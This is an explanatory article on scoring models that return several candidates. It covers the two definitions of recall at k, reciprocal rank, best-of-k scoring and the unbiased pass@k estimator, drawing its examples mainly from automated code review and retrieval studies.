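# Recall at k, mean reciprocal rank and best-of-k scoring for models that return several candidates

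## How a model that returns several candidates is scored

Recall at k, mean reciprocal rank and best-of-k scoring are measures for models that answer one request with several outputs. A search engine, for example, returns a list of pages, and a person looks down the list for a useful one. Code-review tools offer several comments on one piece of code, and a language model (a program that writes text one fragment at a time) can produce any number of answers to the same question. Recall at k, in one of its two common definitions, is the share of requests with a right answer among the first k outputs. Best-of-k scoring counts only the best of k outputs. Mean reciprocal rank depends on how early in the list the first right answer comes.

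A test case is an *instance*, and each output the model returns for it is a *candidate*. The *cut-off*, k, is the number of candidates per instance that a measure takes into account.

Automated code review is a useful example because researchers have scored it in many ways. In code review, a developer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code, and writes comments asking for corrections. An automated tool takes the same change and proposes comments itself. Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, surveyed 24 studies and counted 48 different pairings of a task with a measure, 22 of which occurred in only one paper. They also point out that many of the models can suggest several likely comments instead of one, which greatly improves the chance that a relevant comment is among them. The developer then reads down the list.

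### From one code change to one score

In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a change to a project written in Go. The change added a small helper function for deleting a test build, which used V1alpha1, an outdated version of an interface. The human reviewer commented only, "Shouldn't this be V1beta1?"

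For this change, the tool returned five candidate comments in order. Comment 1 was about the format of an error message. Comment 2 was a recommendation to switch to V1beta1. Comment 3 was a request for a log message, comment 4 was a request for a check that the build exists, and comment 5 was about the error message again.

A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, then marks each candidate right or wrong. Only comment 2 matches what the human reviewer wanted, so it is marked right and the other four are marked wrong.

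Next, a formula turns the row of marks into one number for the instance. The measures differ most in this step. Recall at k depends on whether a right mark falls within the first k, reciprocal rank on the position of the first right mark, and best-of-k scoring on the highest mark among the k.

The last step is to average these numbers over all instances. Sun and colleagues had 1,438 instances, and their longest lists averaged 7.2 comments. For these lists, the top comment was correct on 18.96% of instances. At least one of the first three comments was correct on 24.29%, at least one of the first five on 26.70%, and at least one in the whole list on 28.00%. These four figures describe the same comments from the same tool and differ only in the cut-off, so a score of this kind is hard to interpret without k.

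### Where the candidates come from

Some models choose their candidates from a fixed collection, the *candidate pool*. The model scores every item in the pool for the given instance and returns the highest-scoring items in order. Search engines do this with web pages. In code review, Heumüller and Ortmeier describe CommentFinder, a 2022 tool whose pool holds about 134,000 pieces of past code with the comments reviewers made on them. For a new piece of code, CommentFinder finds the ten most similar old ones by comparing which words and symbols they contain, reorders those ten by a finer comparison that takes word order into account, and offers their comments. It can only repeat comments that reviewers have already written. A random ordering of a pool will sometimes put a right item near the top, more often when the pool is small.

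Other models, such as language models, generate their candidates. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some procedure chooses among them. Always choosing the most likely token, called greedy decoding, produces only one output, so generating several candidates requires a different procedure.

Beam search is one way to generate several candidates. It keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, say ten. At each step it extends all ten with every possible next token and keeps the ten most probable results. It ends with ten finished outputs, which it can sort by probability. Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues (2022) used beam search in *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation* to generate 1, 3, 5 and 10 candidate review comments per instance.

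The other method is random sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Repeating the whole run gives another output. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) drew 200 programs per problem from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code.

Beam search and sampling give very different lists. *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues, 2019) prints five captions from each for a photograph of a bus. Beam search produced "A bus is stopped at a bus stop" and four close variants, one of which only replaced "stopped" with "parked". The sampled captions were more varied but worse. One described a man standing by a bus, and another a bus pulling away from a train station. The same trade-off appeared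 in dialogue. Raters found 95% of the beam-search replies fluent, against 55% of the replies from plain sampling, but the sampled replies contained about twice as many distinct word pairs for their length.

Near-copies are a problem when scoring a list, because ten versions of one wrong comment are hardly better than one. This may partly explain why Tufano and colleagues gained so little from longer lists. Their model matched the reviewer's comment on 2.12% of instances with one candidate and 2.44% with ten.

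Practice has moved toward sampling since then. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers of conversational and creative writing systems had largely given up beam search by 2026. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) still recommend it in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of these procedures, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarization. Sun and colleagues got most of their lists more simply, by telling the model to write down every issue it could find in the code change, most urgent first. One run then gives a whole ordered list, and its length varies from change to change. The lists averaged 3.1 comments when the input was only the change itself.

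Measures such as mean reciprocal rank need the candidates to be in order. Ranking from a pool, beam search and prompts that ask for an order all provide one. Random samples have no meaningful order, so they have to be sorted before these measures can be applied. Chen and colleagues tried sorting programs by the average log-probability the model assigned to each program's tokens. With a single sample per problem, the best version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems. Taking the top program out of 100 after sorting raised this to 44.5%. At least one of the 100 programs was correct on 77.5% of the problems, so sorting often left a correct program below first place.

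### Judging one candidate

The strictest rule is exact match, which counts a candidate as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer written by a person. Tufano and colleagues required a comment to match the reviewer's down to the punctuation. The rule is quick to apply and requires no judgment, but it marks every good comment that uses different words as wrong, and the researchers treat their percentages as a lower bound.

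A less strict way to judge a candidate is to measure its similarity to the reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed such a score in *BLEU*, a 2002 paper on machine translation. The score reflects how many of a candidate's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in human reference texts, with a penalty for candidates that are too short. It runs from 0 to 1, and even a human translator scored only 0.3468 against four reference translations and 0.2571 against two.

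As Heumüller and Ortmeier explain, BLEU gives a low score to a review comment that makes the reviewer's point in different words, and a high score to one that reverses the point by adding only "not". BLEU also gives each candidate a graded score instead of marking it correct or incorrect, so identifying the first correct candidate requires a threshold. Best-of-k scoring needs no threshold because it takes the highest score in the list.

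A third way to judge computer programs is to run them. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each, by hand, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Tests can accept many different programs that do the same job, which a comparison with one reference program cannot. They also computed BLEU scores for the programs, and the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

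These scores depend on how thorough the tests are, though. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced more demanding tests for the same problems, and nearly all scores dropped, by up to 19.3% with one program per problem and by up to 28.9% with a hundred. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out that tests also require code that can be run.

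A review comment can't be tested by running it, so Sun and colleagues gave each comment to a second model, which revised the code as the comment suggested. A comment counted as correct if the revised code was identical to the code that the human developer finally wrote. Only 36.09% of the human reviewers' own comments passed this test, so the tool's score of 28.00% is much better than it looks.

Language models are now commonly used as judges. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested how reliable they are. Four senior developers marked which comments identified a real defect in a tenth of the code review comments that several models had generated. The researchers then measured how well automatic judges agreed with the developers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both measure shared wording,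 scored 0.27 and 0.21. Language models that decided whether a comment identified a known defect scored between 0.67 and 0.73. That is well short of perfect, and it comes from one set of code reviews, but the gap is wide enough to make text similarity hard to defend as the main way to judge review comments.

Some researchers no longer use a reference answer. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), a language model labels each review comment accurate, partially accurate or not accurate. Computing recall at k from such labels requires first deciding whether "partially accurate" counts as correct.

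How comments are judged can matter more than which tool wrote them. Across the studies that Heumüller and Ortmeier collected, exact match with a single candidate never exceeded 3%, while human judges accepted between 48% and 56% of comments. These figures come from different tools and data, so they aren't directly comparable, but the tools alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Models A and B

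A small fictional example lets us compare the measures without these complications. Two code-review tools, model A and model B, each return ten comments on each of the same five code changes, and each change is one instance. A judge whose verdicts nobody disputes marks every comment as correct or incorrect. The table gives the position of the first correct comment in each list.

| Instance | Model A | Model B |
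|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | none | 4 |
| 5 | none | 5 |

Model A ranks a correct comment first for three of the five changes, but none of its ten comments is correct for either of the other two. Model B has a correct comment for every change but never ranks it first, and on instance 5 it ranks four wrong comments above the correct one. The table doesn't show which model is better, because a team that wants quick hints might prefer A and a team worried about missed defects might prefer B.

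A developer who starts at the top of the list and recognizes a correct comment on sight must read as many comments as the rank of the first correct one. For model B, that is 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 comments on the five changes. For model A, it is 1 comment on each of three changes, and the model returned no correct comment for the other two. Heumüller and Ortmeier suggest that recall at k and mean reciprocal rank, computed at several values of k, could indicate how many candidates a developer would need to examine.

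How many comments a developer will actually read depends on their time and patience, and perhaps on how many bad suggestions the tool has made recently. Tufano and colleagues thought that several recommendations might do more harm than good and gave most weight to their results at k = 1, but this was an opinion they hadn't tested. Finding out requires evidence of what developers do, such as records of which comments they open and where they stop. If they stop after three, model B's correct comments on instances 4 and 5 go unread, but the scores in the table stay the same.

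## Recall at k and its two definitions

Two measures are called recall at k. The *hit rate at k* is the share of instances with at least one correct candidate among the first k. *Fractional recall at k* is the share of an instance's correct items that appear among the first k, averaged over all instances. Both run from 0 to 1.

To write the hit rate as a formula, let r be the position of the first correct candidate in an instance's list, with r infinite if the list has none. The instance scores h = 1 if r ≤ k, and h = 0 otherwise. For N instances:

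hit rate at k = (sum of h over all instances) / N

For fractional recall, let m be the number of correct items that exist for the instance, and c the number of them among the first k candidates. The instance scores f = c / m, and:

fractional recall at k = (sum of f over all instances) / N

The hit rate is also a special case of the best-of-k score, in which every candidate scores either 0 or 1.

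Suppose a code change contains four defects and a tool writes ten comments on it. Comments 2, 4, 8 and 10 each point out a different defect. The first five comments cover two of the four defects, so for this change the hit rate at 5 is 1 and the fractional recall at 5 is 0.5. At k = 10, both are 1.

If the change had only one defect, m would be 1 and f, like h, could only be 0 or 1. The two measures therefore agree on data with one correct item per instance. With more correct items, f can be smaller than h but never larger, because h is 1 if any correct item is among the first k, while f is 1 only if all of them are.

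Fractional recall also requires a full count of the correct items, including those the model never returned, while the hit rate requires only a verdict on each of the first k candidates. When a model writes its own candidates, the evaluator also has to count each defect only once, since two comments about the same defect cover one item.

### Which definition papers use

Papers published in 2026 use both definitions under the same name. *UniRank* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to order mixed lists of text passages and images, and defines "Recall@k" as the hit rate. The model scored 95.6% at k = 5 on a search task over scientific papers, meaning that it placed at least one relevant item among the first five for 95.6% of the questions. This is a weaker result than finding 95.6% of the relevant items. *Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,475 questions about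 Chinese business law, also defines Recall@K as the share of questions with the right content in the first K results.

By contrast, Prasad, Nagendra and Raghavan (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems*, use the fractional definition. Their best overall Recall@20 was 0.51, on 320 questions about classical Indian texts. The Recall@5 and Recall@20 scores measure different things, though their names don't indicate this.

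*A Study of Prior Case Retrieval* (Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for the same ranking, calling them hit rate and recall. The task was to find the earlier court cases that an Indian judgment cites. The test set has 237 judgments with about seven cited cases each on average, and a keyword-matching method ranked the candidates. The paper also gives precision, the share of the first k candidates that are correct.

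| k | Hit rate | Fractional recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3846 | 0.0901 | 0.3846 |
| 10 | 0.7222 | 0.3016 | 0.1658 |
| 100 | 0.8675 | 0.5440 | 0.0354 |
| 200 | 0.9145 | 0.6384 | 0.0216 |

At k = 10 the hit rate is more than twice the fractional recall. The official score in this study is based on another version, pooled recall, which divides the number of cited cases found across all judgments by the total number of cited cases. The precision and F1 figures that Sha and colleagues report imply a pooled recall of about 0.22 at k = 10. Pooled recall is lower than fractional recall here because it gives more weight to judgments with many citations, and ten results cover a smaller share of a long citation list.

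The first row of the table can help identify which definition a paper uses when the paper doesn't state it. At k = 1, the hit rate is the share of instances whose top candidate is correct, so it always equals precision at 1. A "recall at 1" below the precision at 1 therefore can't be a hit rate.

According to Heumüller and Ortmeier, Gupta and Sundaresan were the first to use recall at k in code review, in 2018, and they defined it as the hit rate, the share of code changes with at least one valid comment among the top k suggestions. Siow, Gao and colleagues (2019) adopted the measure in *CORE*, a tool that recommends past review comments for new code. The wording of their definition is hard to follow, but their formula is the hit rate.

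The choice of definition made no difference to the results of Siow and colleagues. Their model ranked 50 comments for each code change, and they counted only the reviewer's actual comment as correct. With one correct item, both definitions give the same number. Heumüller and Ortmeier note that the standard definition from information retrieval, fractional recall, would apply where a code change can have several valid comments. This is true of most code changes with several defects, so later researchers who use the name "recall at k" also have to decide which definition suits their data.

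Hit rate at k also has other names in code review. RevSpot, a 2022 tool that predicts which lines will receive comments, reports hit rate at 10 as "accuracy at 10", the share of files in which at least one of the ten highest-ranked lines received a comment.

### The hit rate as a curve

Plotting the hit rate against k gives a curve whose height at k is the share of instances with a correct candidate at position k or earlier. The curve is the cumulative distribution of the first correct position, so its rise from k − 1 to k is the share of instances whose first correct candidate is exactly at position k.

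For models A and B from the previous section, the curve follows directly from the positions of their first correct comments.

| k | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Model A's curve is flat at 0.6, because a longer list never adds a correct comment. Model B's curve starts at 0, meets model A's at k = 3 and reaches 1 at k = 5. Comparing the models only at k = 1 would favor A, while comparing them only at k = 5 would favor B. At k = 3 their recall is equal, although A ranks all its correct comments first and B ranks none first.

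CORE's hit rates were 0.113, 0.247, 0.333 and 0.482 at k = 1, 3, 5 and 10. The reviewer's comment was therefore first for 11.3% of the code changes, second or third for 13.4%, fourth or fifth for 8.6%, between sixth and tenth for 14.9%, and below tenth for the remaining 51.8%. Each list had 50 candidates, so a random order would put the correct comment in the first ten 20% of the time. The list always includes the correct comment, so CORE's hit rate must reach 1 by k = 50, unlike model A's.

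The curves of real models can also cross. Siow and colleagues tested a version of CORE without its attention mechanism, which gives more weight to informative words. The full model was slightly better at k = 1 (0.113 against 0.107), and the reduced one was slightly better at k = 10 (0.498 against 0.482). They preferred the full model because developers generally want relevant comments ranked higher. The differences are small, but reporting only k = 10 would have made the reduced model look better.

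### What the score does not depend on

Neither measure depends on the order of the first k candidates. At k = 5, model A's first instance and model B's fifth instance both have a hit rate of 1, although A's list has a correct comment at the top and B's has four wrong comments above the correct one. Reporting several cut-offs recovers some of the information about order, as the curves show.

Candidates below position k don't count. At k = 5, a correct comment in sixth place scores the same as no correct comment.

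Wrong candidates have no direct effect on either score. In the ranking that Sha and colleagues tested, the hit rate rose from 0.72 at k = 10 to 0.91 at k = 200, but only about four of the 200 cases were relevant on average. Neither measure can fall as k grows, and a model that returned its entire candidate pool would score 1 on both if the pool contained the correct items. Even when the score at a large k is high, a user may therefore have to read many wrong candidates to find the correct ones.

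The hit rate also stays the same when the list contains more correct items after the first. This is reasonable if one good answer is enough, but some questions need several pieces of evidence together. Prasad and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure that counts a question as a success only if the first k passages include a complete set of the passages needed to answer it. They applied it to 15 questions that require connecting facts from different passages. For one of their systems, 9 of the questions had a complete set among the first 20 passages, while the reported scores imply that at least 14 had some relevant passage.

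### The ceiling on fractional recall

When an instance has m correct items and m is greater than k, its fractional recall can't exceed k / m, because the list holds at most k of them. If a code change has 20 defects and the cut-off is 5, five comments that each find a different defect score only 0.25. The hit rate can still reach 1, since it requires only one correct candidate.

The effect is large in the court case data. When the top-ranked case was relevant, it made up on average only about 23% of the relevant cases for that judgment, although no ranking could have done better at k = 1. Prasad and colleagues, whose data vary widely in the number of relevant passages, similarly point out that a ranking can be precise near the top and still have modest recall if there are many passages to find.

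One correction, sometimes called capped recall, divides by the smaller of k and m:

capped recall at k = c / min(k, m)

If four of the first five comments on the change with 20 defects are correct and point out different defects, fractional recall at 5 is 4 / 20 = 0.2 and capped recall at 5 is 4 / 5 = 0.8. The two are equal when m is no larger than k. When m is larger, capped recall equals precision at k.

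Capped recall has two drawbacks. It can fall as k grows. If the first comment is correct and the second is wrong, the score drops from 1 at k = 1 to 0.5 at k = 2. It also doesn't show how many defects were missed. A team that needs to fix all 20 defects has learned about only four, so the uncapped score of 0.2 describes its position better than the capped score of 0.8.

Another way to remove the ceiling is to let the cut-off vary. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) describes R-precision, which sets k to the number of correct items for each instance. For the change with four defects, k is 4, and two of the first four comments are correct, so the score is 0.5. A perfect ranking always scores 1, but the length of the list differs from instance to instance, and a person using the tool can't know where the cut-off falls.

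### Recall in nearest-neighbour search

Recall at k has a third meaning in search engineering. Many search systems represent every item as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together. They then search for the k vectors nearest to the query's vector. Comparing the query with every vector is too slow for large collections, so systems use approximate methods that check only some of them.

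In approximate nearest-neighbor search, recall at k is the share of the true k nearest vectors, as found by an exact search, that the approximate search also returns. The denominator is always k, so a recall of 1 is always possible. This recall does not measure whether the results are useful. An approximate search can have a recall of 1 and still return nothing that helps the person searching, if the exact search results are unhelpful too.

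Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, argue that this measure makes approximate methods look worse than they are. It counts a missed neighbour as a complete loss, even if the item returned in its place is almost as close to the query. Such close substitutes are common when vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, because many items are then at nearly the same distance from the query.

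They propose comparing distances instead. For each position, they divide the returned item's distance from the query by that of the true neighbour at that position, average these ratios over the k positions and take the inverse. If a search returns six of the ten true neighbours, and the item at each position is at most 2% farther away than the true neighbour there, recall is 0.6 but the new score is at least 0.98.

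In tests of five search methods on six datasets, reaching a given level of the new score took much less computation than reaching the same level of recall. On its own this is weak evidence, since a score that tends to stay close to 1 is easier to push above a fixed threshold. The tests on practical tasks are more convincing. On four image datasets, lowering recall at 100 from 1.0 to 0.4 barely changed the share of retrieved images of the right class. When a language model used the retrieved texts to answer questions, the quality of its answers also remained about the same.

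These results are averages, however, and an average can hide a minority of difficult queries. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis also summarize an earlier study in which, for this reason, systems with similar average recall led to noticeably different answers. A missed neighbour could matter a great deal when only one document contains the answer.

### Whether recall matters to the person searching

Diaz and colleagues found that, on average, about a third of the full papers at the ACM Conference on Recommender Systems have measured recall since the conference began. But some researchers doubt that recall captures anything a user cares about.

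*Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2008) argues that recall is a poor basis for measuring satisfaction because users of a real system cannot judge it. A person who has read ten search results knows whether they were useful, but not how many useful results the system failed to show. William Cooper raised the related objection that people are often satisfied without getting every relevant item, so their satisfaction depends on how many they want.

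Both objections apply mainly to fractional recall. For each instance, the hit rate records only whether the first k candidates include a correct one, and a person who can recognize a correct candidate can check that.

Diaz and colleagues defend recall by noting, first, that some people need every relevant item, for example when they search for patents or review the scientific literature. Second, people who make the same request may want different things. Someone who searches for "salsa" may want a recipe or a dance, and a relevant article is of no use to someone who has already read it. They therefore treat each relevant item as something that some user might need, and look at the user whom the ranking serves worst, who needs only the lowest-ranked relevant item. That user must read as far down the ranking as someone who wants every relevant item.

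The argument gives a good reason to care about coverage, but it doesn't show that users can perceive recall or that higher recall makes them more satisfied. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test their approach with records of user behavior or with user studies, since it deliberately emphasizes needs that are rare in such data. I think the defense is strongest where an omission does harm that nobody notices at the time. For example, a defect that a review tool misses harms the team even if no developer could have known that a comment was missing from the list.

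The defense also supports a measure with no cut-off better than it supports recall at k. With a cut-off of 10, a relevant item has the same effect on the score in position 11 as in position 100,000, though a person who needs it would reach it much sooner in position 11. Diaz and colleagues therefore propose total search efficiency, which depends only on the position of the last relevant item.

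## Best-of-k scoring and pass@k

The *best-of-k score* works with graded scores such as BLEU as well as with verdicts of right or wrong. It takes the highest score among an instance's first k candidates and averages these maxima over all N instances:

best-of-k score = (sum of max(s1, ..., sk) over all instances) / N

The best-of-k score of an instance is max(s1, ..., sk), where s1 is the score of the first candidate, s2 the score of the second, and so on. Suppose a tool returns three comments on a code change, and they score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in that order. The instance scores 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.5 at k = 2. It still scores 0.5 at k = 3, because the third comment scores lower than the second.

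Papers usually add the cut-off to the name of the underlying score, as in BLEU@10 or exact match@10. Heumüller and Ortmeier interpret all such names in code review as the best score in each list, averaged over all lists. The hit rate is the best-of-k score when each candidate is marked 0 or 1, so exact match@10 is a hit rate that counts only candidates that match the reference exactly.

### How the score rises with k

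The best-of-k score can't fall as k grows if the longer list begins with the shorter one, because adding a candidate never lowers a maximum. But repeating a beam search with a larger width may lose an output that the narrower search found, and the score could then drop.

How much a best-of-k score rises with k depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose that each of two comments has a 30% chance of being right. If the second is a near-copy of the first, they are right or wrong together, so the chance that at least one is right stays at 30%. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. If they can never both be right, for example because they give rival explanations of the same bug, the chance is 60%. The average quality of the comments is the same in all three cases, so the higher scores come only from variety.

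Variety helps only if some candidates are good, since ten different wrong comments still score 0. Sampling at a higher temperature often makes candidates more varied but worse on average, which can raise the score at k = 10 and lower it at k = 1.

Graded scores also rise with k even when the candidates are no better. A BLEU score depends partly on lucky overlaps in wording, and a longer list has more chances of one. If scores were spread evenly and at random between 0 and 0.2, a single candidate would average 0.10 and the best of ten about 0.18.

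Right-or-wrong judgments have a similar problem with false acceptances. If a set of tests passes 2% of incorrect programs, and these errors are independent, it will pass at least one of ten incorrect programs about 18% of the time. This may be why the more demanding tests for HumanEval lowered scores more with a hundred programs per problem than with one.

### Published scores in code review

Heumüller and Ortmeier found that published BLEU-4 scores (BLEU on sequences of up to four words) for tools that write review comments ranged from 1% to 12% at k = 1 and from 2% to 23% at k = 10. Their survey also lists 14.84% at k = 1 for RevCom, a tool that retrieves past comments from the same project, so the top of the first range should be closer to 15%. The ranges cover different tools and datasets, so they don't show how much any one tool gains from a longer list.

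Heumüller and Ortmeier interpret these scores using Google's guide for machine translation. In that guide, scores below 10% are "almost useless", scores from 10% to 19% mean the translation is hard to understand, and scores from about 20% mean it is acceptable but has significant grammatical errors. They conclude that, if the guide applies to review comments at all, the best tools may be on the verge of becoming useful.

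That conclusion depends on the scores at k = 10. The guide is for scoring a single translation of each text, while a BLEU@10 of 23% is the score of the best of ten comments, chosen by comparing each with the human reviewer's comment. At k = 1, no score in the survey reaches 20%.

BLEU@k also depends on scoring details. BLEU was designed to give one score for a whole test set, but picking the best of ten comments requires a score for each comment. A short comment that shares no four-word sequence with the reference then scores zero, unless the researchers apply smoothing, a small adjustment to the counts. Heumüller and Ortmeier rarely found such choices stated in the papers, though they could usually work them out from the published code.

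Longer lists help little in the related task of rewriting code after a review. Exact match ranged from 12% to 30% at k = 1 and from 19% to 32% at k = 10. CodeReviewer, the model with the highest score, gained only two percentage points from nine extra candidates. Heumüller and Ortmeier suggest that the model may have fitted its training data too closely, or that test answers may have leaked into that data. Either could make the ten candidates nearly identical.

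### CommentFinder's lead at k = 1 and k = 10

The evaluation of CommentFinder, which reuses reviewers' comments on similar past code, shows how much the choice of k can affect a comparison. Its developers compared it with Tufano and colleagues' model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that writes new comments. In relative terms, CommentFinder's BLEU-4 was 3% higher at k = 1 and 28% higher at k = 10.

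Exact match shows a similar pattern, with CommentFinder holding a relative lead over Tufano and colleagues' transformer of 32% at k = 1 and 51% at k = 10. The transformer matched the reviewer's comment on 2.12% of instances at k = 1 and 2.44% at k = 10, so CommentFinder must have matched it on about 2.8% and 3.7%. Going from one candidate to ten added about 0.9 percentage points for CommentFinder and 0.3 for the transformer.

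The most likely reason is how each tool builds its list. CommentFinder takes its ten comments from ten different pieces of past code, so they can be about quite different things. The transformer generates its ten with beam search, which tends to produce near-copies. This explanation is an inference from how the tools work, not a measured result.

Rare words may also contribute. Hong and Baik (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation*, point out that generation models favor common words, while retrieved comments can contain rare ones. About 73% of the comments in their training data contain at least one token that occurs at most 100 times across all the comments. A retrieved comment can therefore share an unusual phrase with the reference, and ten retrieved comments have ten chances to do so.

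In one of their examples, a human reviewer wrote that a function should return ReadOnlyArray instead of ReadOnlyArrayInterface, and added that the second is internal for Java. A generating model produced only "It should return ReadOnlyArray here." CommentFinder returned an old comment with almost the same two sentences as the human's, but about ReadOnlyDictionary, which is the wrong class. BLEU rewards the retrieved comment for sharing far more wording with the reference, although a developer who followed it literally would make a mistake.

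Hong and Baik also reran both tools on the same dataset, scoring only the top comment. CommentFinder's BLEU-4 was 12.41% and the transformer's was 9.32%, a lead of 33% compared with the published 3%. Much of this difference may come from a weaker copy of the transformer. CommentFinder's exact match was 2.80%, as the original figures imply, but the transformer's was 0.87%, below its published 2.12%. The new run is therefore weak evidence that CommentFinder's lead at k = 1 was larger than first reported.

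A higher BLEU score did not mean better comments in their manual check either. They sorted the top comments on 100 pieces of code into exact matches, comments with the same meaning as the reviewer's, other useful suggestions, and incorrect comments. CommentFinder had 43 comments in the first three groups, and the transformer had 46. This difference is too small to favor the transformer, but it does not support a 33% lead for CommentFinder.

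### Pass@k for random samples

The usual measure for random samples is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Researchers use it mainly for computer programs, which they can check by running tests, and for mathematics problems with a known answer.

Let p be the probability that a single sample solves a given problem. The sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, as separate runs on the same prompt are, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore succeeds with probability:

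pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a problem with p = 0.3, pass@k is 0.30 at k = 1, 0.51 at k = 2, 0.83 at k = 5 and 0.97 at k = 10. The pass@k of a set of problems is the average of the problems' pass@k values, each computed with its own p. This is the expected hit rate for k random samples per problem.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes methods in which the model learns from its earlier attempts, such as by using error messages to repair a failed program.

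### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

In practice p is unknown, so an evaluator draws n samples for a problem and counts the number c that pass. Substituting the estimate c/n for p in the formula for pass@k gives a result that is too low on average.

The smallest example has two samples, k = 2 and a true p of 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. Both samples fail a quarter of the time, and the formula then gives 0. Exactly one passes half the time, so c/n is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.75. Both pass a quarter of the time, and the formula gives 1. The formula's average is therefore 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, below the true 0.75.

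This happens because pass@k rises steeply with p at first and then levels off. If c/n is too low, the estimate of pass@k falls by more than it would rise if c/n were too high by the same amount, so the errors don't cancel on average. At k = 1 the formula is a straight line, so the bias disappears.

Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval, used an estimator without this bias:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

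C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the evaluator's n samples contain C(n, k) possible groups of k. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the fraction in the formula is the share of groups in which every sample failed. Each group consists of k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected value of that share is also (1 − p)^k. One minus the fraction is therefore an *unbiased* estimate of pass@k, meaning that it is correct on average.

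In the example with two samples, the only group of two contains both. The estimate is 0 if both fail and 1 otherwise, and it averages 0.75, which is the true value.

Suppose 3 of 10 samples pass and k is 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five samples, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The simple formula gives 1 − (1 − 3/10)^5 = 0.832. This is lower because the formula amounts to drawing five samples with replacement, so some draws can repeat a sample that has already failed.

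An evaluator needs at least k samples per problem to use the unbiased estimator, and preferably many more. With ten samples and k = 10, there is only one group of ten, so the estimate for a single problem is always 0 or 1. If the true p is 0.1, pass@10 is 0.65, and the standard deviation of its estimate (the typical distance from the true value) is 0.48. The standard deviation of the pass@1 estimate from the same ten samples is 0.09. Averaging over many problems or drawing more samples per problem reduces this noise.

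For each problem, the estimates at different values of k are also computed from the same n and c, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. A smooth curve of pass@k from k = 1 to k = 100 is based on one count of correct samples per problem, though it can look like a hundred measurements.

### The same estimator for graded scores

The same idea works for graded scores such as BLEU. The evaluator lists every group of k samples, takes the highest score in each group, and averages these maxima. With the scores in order from lowest to highest, x1 to xn, there is a short formula:

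estimated best-of-k score = (sum of xi × C(i − 1, k − 1) for i from k to n) / C(n, k)

The score xi is the highest in C(i − 1, k − 1) groups of size k, because the other k − 1 members must all come from the i − 1 scores below it. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the unbiased estimator of pass@k.

For the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the three possible pairs have maxima of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, so the estimate at k = 2 is their average, 0.433. At k = 1 the estimate is the average of the three scores, 0.333, and at k = 3 it is 0.5. When the same three scores came from a ranked list, the score at k = 1 was 0.2, because the tool had put that comment first. The order of random samples is arbitrary, so a best-of-1 score of 0.2 would only reflect which sample the evaluator drew first.

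### Two models with the same pass@1

A model's pass@1 doesn't determine its pass@10. Consider two fictional models, C and D, that both have a pass@1 of 0.3. Model C solves any given problem in 30% of its samples, on average. Model D always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. With ten independent samples per problem, model C's pass@10 is about 0.97. Model D's stays at 0.3 because it fails the same problems every time.

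Pooling all the samples gives both models a success rate of 0.3, and applying the formula to that rate gives both a pass@10 of 0.97. This is right for model C but far too high for model D. Pooling never underestimates pass@k, because for a given average p, pass@k is highest when all problems are equally hard. The evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each problem and then average the results.

Real models fall between C and D. Codex's success rate on HumanEval was 37.7% with one sample per problem, and more than a fifth of the problems remained unsolved after a hundred samples each. If all the problems had been equally hard for Codex, its success rate would have risen to over 99% with ten samples.

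### Predicting pass@k at large k

Some evaluators want to know pass@k for values of k much larger than the number of samples they can practically draw per problem. For example, a company with hundreds of millions of users may need to know how often a rare failure will occur. The unbiased estimator can't be used in these cases because it needs at least k samples per problem, or 100,000 samples for 100 problems and k = 1,000.

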